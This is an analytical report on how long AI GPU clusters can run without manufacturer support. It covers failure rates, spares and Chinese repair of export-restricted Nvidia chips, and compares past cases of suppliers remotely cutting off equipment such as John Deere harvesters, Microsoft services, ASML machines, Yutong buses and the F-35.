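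A count of working chips can overstate how many servers still work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Google, a failed component stops the whole machine. If 9% of chips failed at random each year, only about 130 of the 1,250 eight-GPU servers would still have all their original GPUs working after three years. Technicians could raise that to about 940 fully working servers by moving good GPUs out of damaged ones. Titan's operators moved about 16% of its GPUs at some point, so swapping is realistic if the chips are removable and the staff know how to test them.

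### Unsupported chips in China

China has the closest thing to a real test of repair without Nvidia. The US government barred sales of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there. Many of these chips reached the country anyway, some through smuggling. By July 2025, around a dozen small companies were repairing them, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg.

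One company in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. Another could repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of the chip's original price. Repair services included software tests, fan repairs, work on circuit boards and GPU memory, and the replacement of broken parts.

At full capacity, those two companies could handle 8,400 chips a year. If chips fail at 9% a year, that is enough to cover every failure in a fleet of about 93,000. But neither company gave a success rate, so p in the model is unknown. It is probably well above zero for common faults, since customers would be unlikely to keep paying for repairs that rarely worked.

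The report does not identify the source of the parts. Dead GPUs are one likely source, and relying on them would limit how many failed chips a shop could repair. If it strips one dead GPU for every two it fixes, for example, it can save at most two thirds of them.

Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That would mean 20% to 50% of chips need some repair each year, far more than in Meta's or Delta's records. Repairers may overestimate the rate because they see mostly broken chips, and their figure includes minor work such as fixing a fan. Hard use could also explain part of the gap, since some of the chips had been running around the clock for years.

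An Nvidia spokesperson said that using restricted products without approved support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair companies' growth is good evidence against this, although Nvidia may be right that unofficial repairs are less reliable than its own. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under warranty, which normally lasts three years.

More recent evidence shows continuing Chinese demand for restricted Nvidia processors. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures and found Chinese computing projects tied to these processors worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) in total, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia faces China AI crisis as $3 billion pipeline draws US scrutiny* (2026). The total includes buildings, power systems and projects not yet built.

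Even if buyers had spent all 23 billion yuan on eight-chip H200 servers, they would have got only about 92,000 chips at late-2025 prices, or 31,000 at asking prices a year later. The projects therefore probably involve tens of thousands of high-end chips at most, which is still a large fleet to run without the manufacturer's support.

Smaller purchases show that buyers with little hope of official support still want the chips. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US export blacklist, bought two H200s in October 2026. The university paid 874,700 yuan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). At about 437,000 yuan per chip, even a 20,000-yuan repair would cost less than 5% as much as a replacement.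 Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a sanctioned supercomputing centre in Jinan was also still getting Nvidia products.

All of this evidence has a selection problem. Working clusters attract customers, new contracts and press attention, while a failed cluster may sit unnoticed in a warehouse. Procurement records show what people bought or planned to buy, but not whether it was running a year later. China's experience shows that restricted chips can run for years without official support, but not what share of them do. To measure that share, researchers would need to follow every chip in a set of purchases, including the ones that owners gave up on.

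### Russia after 2022

Russia is a weaker test, mainly of access to software. Nvidia stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022 and announced in October that it would end all activities there. Intel suspended its Russian business in April. Russian users lost direct access to Intel's driver downloads during 2022 but had it back by early 2023.

A block based on location is easy to avoid with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Users could also get copies of the files from someone abroad. Chips already installed in Russia kept working, as one would expect when a maker withdraws support but doesn't disable the chips remotely. But most of the affected machines were ordinary computers, not AI clusters, so the episode provides no failure rate for the model. It is also weak evidence about paid licences or repairs, which are harder to get through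 a VPN than a free driver.

### The parts that are hardest to replace

Memory failure is probably the hardest common GPU fault to repair. It caused more interruptions than anything else in Meta's newer job. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, perhaps because H100s have more memory. On recent chips, the memory is in the same package as the processor, so technicians cannot simply plug in a replacement.

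On Delta, swapping in a spare row of memory worked for about half the double-bit errors, which ordinary error correction cannot repair. If the swap fails, the chip may still be able to stop using the damaged area, but a GPU that keeps producing such errors eventually needs replacing.

Other parts are easier to find. Five of the eight parts that Cao and colleagues replaced were ordinary processors, which are widely available second-hand. Several companies make standard network cards, storage drives and power supplies. NVLink switches and the boards that hold the GPUs are harder to find because they must match Nvidia's design. NVLink faults were the most common type of fault in Lablup's cluster, although the recommended fix was a reset.

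Some faults need new firmware instead of a new part. In Meta's newer job, a firmware bug prevented storage drives from saving data. On Delta, the GPU System Processor failed to respond 2,136 times, and more than 99% of these errors left the GPU unusable until staff reset it or rebooted the server. Cui and colleagues list firmware bugs as one possible cause and note that Amazon's cloud division recommends turning the processor off for stability. Blackwell owners cannot turn it off, because their driver needs the processor to work. If a bug like this affected their cluster, they would have to keep resetting GPUs or rebooting servers, or get corrected firmware from Nvidia.

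Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job, but heat can shorten a chip's life. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that more than 90% of the best-placed GPUs in the coolest section of Titan's cabinets lasted six years, compared with just over 60% in the warmest positions. An owner without the maker's support could improve the cooling or run the chips more slowly. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* suggests lower clock speeds for servers with repeated faults.

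A cheap missing part can keep many expensive chips idle, according to Jason Hoffman of the data-centre company Switch in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). He says the main cost of a failed pump or breaker is the lost revenue from the computers, not the replacement part.

Owners also need to know which part has failed. A Google server has more than 100 replaceable parts, and technicians can fix many faults by taking out one component and reconnecting it. An AI system that Google built to identify faulty parts reduced downtime on GPU machines by 18.3%. But Wen and colleagues found that collecting enough data to train such a system from scratch for a new type of machine can take more than a year. An owner cut off with brand-new servers would therefore have more trouble identifying faulty parts than one whose staff had repaired the same model for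 years.

#### How many spares an owner needs

Operators already keep spare capacity to cover machines that are out of service. Lablup's partners kept three of their 63 servers in reserve, and Cao and colleagues bought 10% more GPUs than they needed. Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems like Delta would need 5% to 20% extra. These reserves are mostly meant for temporary downtime, so they may be too small to last years without replacements.

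To keep 10,000 GPUs running for three years without repairs, an owner would need about 2,700 spares at the Llama 3 failure rate of 9% a year, or about 990 at the 3.3% rate from Meta's newer job. A 10% reserve, or 1,000 spares, would last only about 13 months at the Llama 3 rate but the full three years at the lower one. If the owner could repair two thirds of the failed chips, about 900 spares would be enough at the higher rate and 330 at the lower.

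Spare GPUs are expensive to keep unused, especially at Chinese prices. An owner might do better to buy extra network equipment, cooling parts and boards first, since a shortage of any of these could put working chips out of use. Keeping a few complete spare servers also helps, because technicians can swap in their parts to find a fault.

### When a working chip is no longer worth running

A chip can become uneconomic long before it breaks. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a data centre with limited power may earn more by replacing old hardware that still runs. Goedecke's example is Nvidia's B100, which supposedly uses twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work.

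This may explain why people often say that AI chips last only three years. Goedecke traces the claim to an anonymous investor's post, which quoted an unnamed Google architect. Evidence from operators suggests that the chips physically last longer. Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips of its own design at full use. According to Fintool, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in early 2026 that it had retired A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, only when they failed.

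Owners can extend a chip's useful life by giving it easier work. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, expects a typical GPU to spend its first two years training leading models, the next two answering users' requests quickly, and the last two on less urgent jobs.

The second-hand V100 cluster compared better with new chips on a small language model than on a large one. With a model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), the cluster cost less over three years than a new B200, even including electricity. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the 128 V100s together produced about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) per second, while eight B200s produced about 37,000. At Chinese electricity prices, the V100s cost about 40 times as much to power for the same output.

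Those V100s sold for $10,000 each when new and cost about $60 by March 2026. Old chips lose value quickly when owners can buy better ones. In China, H200 prices rose steeply even though newer chips were available elsewhere. An owner cut off from both new chips and support would have good reason to keep repairing hardware that an American cloud company might already have replaced.

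## Cases where suppliers cut off other installed equipment

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a confirmed case of a supplier remotely shutting down AI chips that a customer owned. The closest event involved rented computing. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

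There are more precedents in other industries. Someone apparently locked stolen farm machinery remotely, and Microsoft suspended a paying customer's services because of sanctions. But suppliers could usually do this because customers relied on a live connection, an account or constant maintenance, and a well-prepared AI cluster depends much less on all three.

### Farm machines stolen from Melitopol

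In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They drove some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and onboard GPS units showed where the machines were going. Once there, the troops could not start the combine harvesters. *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report carried by CTV News, quotes a local contact as saying that the harvesters "were locked remotely".

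This appears to be a real case of remote disablement, but the evidence is thinner than the number of articles about it suggests. CNN relied on one unnamed contact for its account of the lockout, which DW, the trade publication Farm Equipment and other outlets repeated. The contact said that harvesters had been locked, but did not say that all 27 machines had been. The Drive noted that the reports did not identify who had disabled the equipment, while Farm Equipment attributed the lockout to the dealer, Agrotek.

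Nobody explained how the lock worked or when it took effect. Someone may have sent a command during the journey, or the harvesters may have needed a code that the thieves lacked. The thieves had reportedly found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, but it is unknown whether the consultants succeeded. CNN's contact expected that the thieves could at least sell the harvesters for parts.

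If Agrotek gave the order, the rightful owner locked out thieves, which is almost the opposite of what AI chip buyers fear. But the technology would work equally well against a customer. The closest equivalent to a stolen harvester is a smuggled GPU. The main technical difference is that John Deere can control some functions of its machines wirelessly, while a GPU has no known wireless link of its own, so a command has to come through the owner's network.

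### Nayara Energy's suspended services

Nayara Energy, which is partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. After the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, Microsoft suspended the company's email, Teams messaging and other services. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to products it held under "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

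Nayara sued, and the Delhi High Court issued a notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Rediff dates the suspension to the same Monday as the court's notice. The outage would then have lasted about two days, but Nayara would have had to get its case before a judge within hours. An earlier suspension seems more likely, in which case the outage could have lasted up to 12 days.

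Microsoft decided to suspend Nayara's services, and news reports do not establish whether EU law required it to. When Microsoft restored the services, it said it was still in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara said the court had ruled in its favour. But Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that Nayara withdrew its petition, so the case set no precedent on whether Microsoft had the right to suspend the services.

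Nayara cut back its refining at about the same time. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, rather than to Microsoft's actions.

For owners of AI chips, the closest parallel is a cluster that gets its virtual-GPU licences from Nvidia's cloud. Like Nayara, its owner could lose the service because of a decision in another country, even after paying in full. An American company cut off Nayara, an Indian customer, after a European decision, so good relations with Washington may not be enough to prevent a cutoff.

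### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Everyone agrees that someone disconnected him, but they disagree about who did it.

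Microsoft (2025) acknowledged a process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", but did not say who disconnected him. It said it had never suspended its services to the International Criminal Court as a whole. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Brad Smith repeated this to journalists in June. Both statements are consistent with the Associated Press's report, which concerned one person's account.

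In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further, telling British MPs that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides which MPs can use their email. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises an article in The Register. The correction weakens Milward's account but does not by itself prove that Microsoft cut Khan off.

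Whether Microsoft or the ICC disconnected Khan matters for anyone planning for a cutoff. If Microsoft did, an owner can reduce the risk by moving to a system that the supplier cannot reach. If the ICC did it to avoid breaking US sanctions, moving would not help, because the court would have been enforcing the sanctions itself. A bank that owns AI chips might similarly turn them off on its lawyers' advice, even if Nvidia had no access to them.

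Khan got around the problem by changing email provider, which is much easier than replacing a data centre. In October 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. The legal scholar Benjamin Thorne warned that the court's evidence-management platform might remain a "critical vulnerability", according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025).

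### ASML's machines in Taiwan

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. Its largest EUV customer is TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's GPUs in Taiwan. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to the version of the article in the Bangkok Post.

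No one is known to have used this capability, and it is unclear how it would work. TNW (2024) reported that ASML could trigger a shutdown through the software updates the machines need during maintenance. The Register could not determine how a shutdown would work, and ASML confirmed only that the equipment needs a lot of maintenance. The reports leave out who would give the order and how long a shutdown would take.

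ASML might not need a kill switch. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without its spare parts. TSMC's engineers do some of the routine maintenance under joint service contracts, so an invader who forced them to cooperate might keep the machines running, but not for long without parts.

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports that an internal ASML presentation listed 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China, and described the machines as continuously communicating with the company. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reports that ASML also argued nobody could run one without its knowledge.

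A continuous connection could carry a shutdown command, but ASML was using it to show where its machines were. In both 2024 and 2026, the company also had reason to stress its control over them, because it was trying to reassure governments that could restrict its sales. Nvidia had the opposite incentive when it denied having a kill switch, because it was addressing worried customers.

### Norway's test of Yutong buses

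The best technical evidence comes from Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo. In 2025 it examined what two electric buses could send and receive, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere.

According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, unlike the Dutch bus, and Yutong had access to its battery and power supply control system through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the Yutong bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not report that Yutong had done so, or that its testers had sent such a command.

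Yutong called this "technically impossible". According to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, the company said that the update system had no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking and sent updates only with the operator's approval. That does not fully answer Ruter, because a bus that loses its power supply will stop even if nobody interferes with the motor or brakes.

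The Danish operator Movia said that neither a hacker nor the supplier could "take control" of the bus, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). This is consistent with Ruter's finding that remote disablement was technically possible, since driving a bus remotely is much harder than cutting its power. A British investigation that ended in January 2026 also found that remote disablement was technically possible, but found no evidence of sabotage.

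In a later Danish review, the accounting firm EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, and Yutong scored 100% on software updates. The review offers limited reassurance, however, because EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

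Ruter also found that the bus's critical functions were easy to isolate, because its systems were not closely integrated and those functions had only one route to the outside world. It began work on firewalls and a way to delay incoming updates so that staff could inspect them first. It warned that later generations of buses would be more integrated and harder to secure.

Governments have mostly chosen to manage the risk. In August 2026 Norway's transport ministry proposed guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security required it, but not a ban, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). Movia estimated that buying European buses instead of Chinese ones would cost it an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year.

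Ruter's test is a useful model for AI chips because Ruter named the component, the channel and the defence. Chinese regulators published nothing comparable about the H20. A similar test of a GPU server could find every outside connection, but the updates would be harder to inspect because Nvidia's most important firmware is closed.

### The F-35's software, data and parts

More than a dozen US allies have bought the F-35, an American stealth fighter. In March 2025, after the United States briefly stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence, some European politicians asked whether it could ground their countries' F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch, and nobody has published evidence of one.

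Even without a kill switch, an F-35 could lose much of its value to a foreign owner if the United States withdrew support. The aircraft uses mission data files to recognise particular radars and missiles, and laboratories in the United States prepare these files for most foreign owners. Maintenance crews depend on an American information system that tracks parts and repairs. Most spare parts come from a shared pool that the US government controls. Israel has negotiated more independence in software and maintenance than other buyers.

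An F-35 cut off by its supplier would probably still fly the next day, but its data would slowly go out of date. Spare parts could be a more urgent problem. Even with full support, only about 55% of the American F-35 fleet was ready for its missions in March 2023, partly because of parts shortages and repair backlogs.

No country with F-35s in service has been completely cut off, so how long a fleet would last without support is disputed. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, but Turkey's aircraft were still in the United States, which kept them. Sharing a pool of parts can also make it difficult to cut off one owner. When Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences to Israel in 2024, it exempted most F-35 parts because withholding them from the pool would have disrupted other countries' fleets.

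Nvidia would have a similar difficulty withholding its ordinary drivers from a particular customer, because everyone gets the same files and can easily pass them on. It could much more easily refuse that customer new GPUs and repairs.

### How the cases compare with AI chips

None of the six cases clearly meets all four conditions for a remote shutdown of equipment on the owner's own site.

| Case | Function | Channel | Authority and access | Owner unable to undo it? |
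|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol harvesters | Reported lock | Wireless link, details unknown | Probably the dealer | Unknown; the thieves sought a bypass |
| Nayara | Account suspension | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft had access; legal right untested | Yes, until Microsoft restored service |
| ICC prosecutor | Account disconnection | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft or the ICC | No; Khan changed provider |
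| ASML machines | Reported shut-off | Reported updates and constant connection | ASML has access; legal basis unclear | Probably, without parts |
| Yutong buses | Possible through power controls | Mobile connection | Yutong has access; no known order | No; Ruter can isolate the bus |
| F-35 | None shown | Supply of data and parts | US government | Partly; stocks buy time |

Nayara comes closest to meeting the test, but it lost a cloud service rather than a machine in its own building. The Melitopol lock may meet the test if the consultants failed.

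The suppliers' power also depends on how well the equipment works without their support. The accounts from Melitopol contain too little technical detail to judge this.

| Equipment | Constant connection | Vendor account | Specialist maintenance | Running in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud services | Needed | Needed | Microsoft does it | Not possible for ordinary cloud services |
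| EUV machines | Reported | Not reported | Frequent | Probably brief without parts |
| Yutong buses | Used for updates and diagnostics | Not reported | Not reported as a constraint | Easy, according to Ruter |
| F-35 | Not needed in flight | US systems supply data and track repairs | Frequent | Possible for a time |
| AI cluster, archived software | Not needed | Needed only for new downloads | Occasional | Probably years |
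| AI cluster, cloud licences | Needed | Needed | Occasional | About a week at full speed |

The ASML comparison is the easiest to misapply to AI chips. An EUV machine would soon stop working if ASML stopped sending parts, so ending support would be almost as effective as a kill switch. AI chips need far less maintenance, and Chinese repair shops have kept banned ones running without Nvidia's help.

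A supplier can also reduce a customer's dependence by selling a different version of the product. Milward told MPs that Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud software, can run some work while disconnected for a period. Buyers of AI clusters can similarly choose between Nvidia's cloud licence server and one on their own site.

### Why the cases give no probability

These six cases became well known because something alarming happened or seemed possible. Journalists rarely write about a sanctioned company whose machines kept working, so the one reported lockout of physical equipment among the six does not mean that an AI chip owner faces a one-in-six risk.

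Suppose 1,000 customers are under sanctions and suppliers cut off 10 of them. If the press covered eight of those cutoffs and two of the 990 cases where nothing happened, someone counting news stories would find a cutoff rate of 80%, when the true rate is 1%. News counts could also understate the rate, because companies may settle disputes privately and a smuggler whose chips stopped working would be unlikely to complain in public.

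A better estimate would start with a list of customers drawn up before anyone knew what their suppliers would do, such as every company the EU sanctioned in July 2025. Researchers could then find out what each company's main suppliers did. This would measure how often suppliers withdraw services, but would not show whether an Nvidia chip has a hidden off-switch.

The rate would also depend on the political situation. Milward told MPs that if Microsoft "started willingly cutting off our customers", it would not have a business for long. That risk is a strong reason for restraint in normal times, but "willingly" excludes cutoffs that Microsoft is forced to make. Microsoft had suspended Nayara's services less than seven months before Milward spoke.

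A single well-documented case can still prove that something is possible. Nayara's experience proves that sanctions will sometimes lead a large American supplier to suspend services that a customer has paid for. Ruter's test is good evidence that a manufacturer can have a way to reach the power controls of a vehicle it has already sold, but neither case shows what is inside an H20 or H200.

The lack of a public case involving AI chips is weak evidence that suppliers have not been shutting them down, because a company that had bought its chips legally would have good reason to protest, as Nayara did. But there would also be no public cases if a government were keeping a secret switch in reserve for a war.
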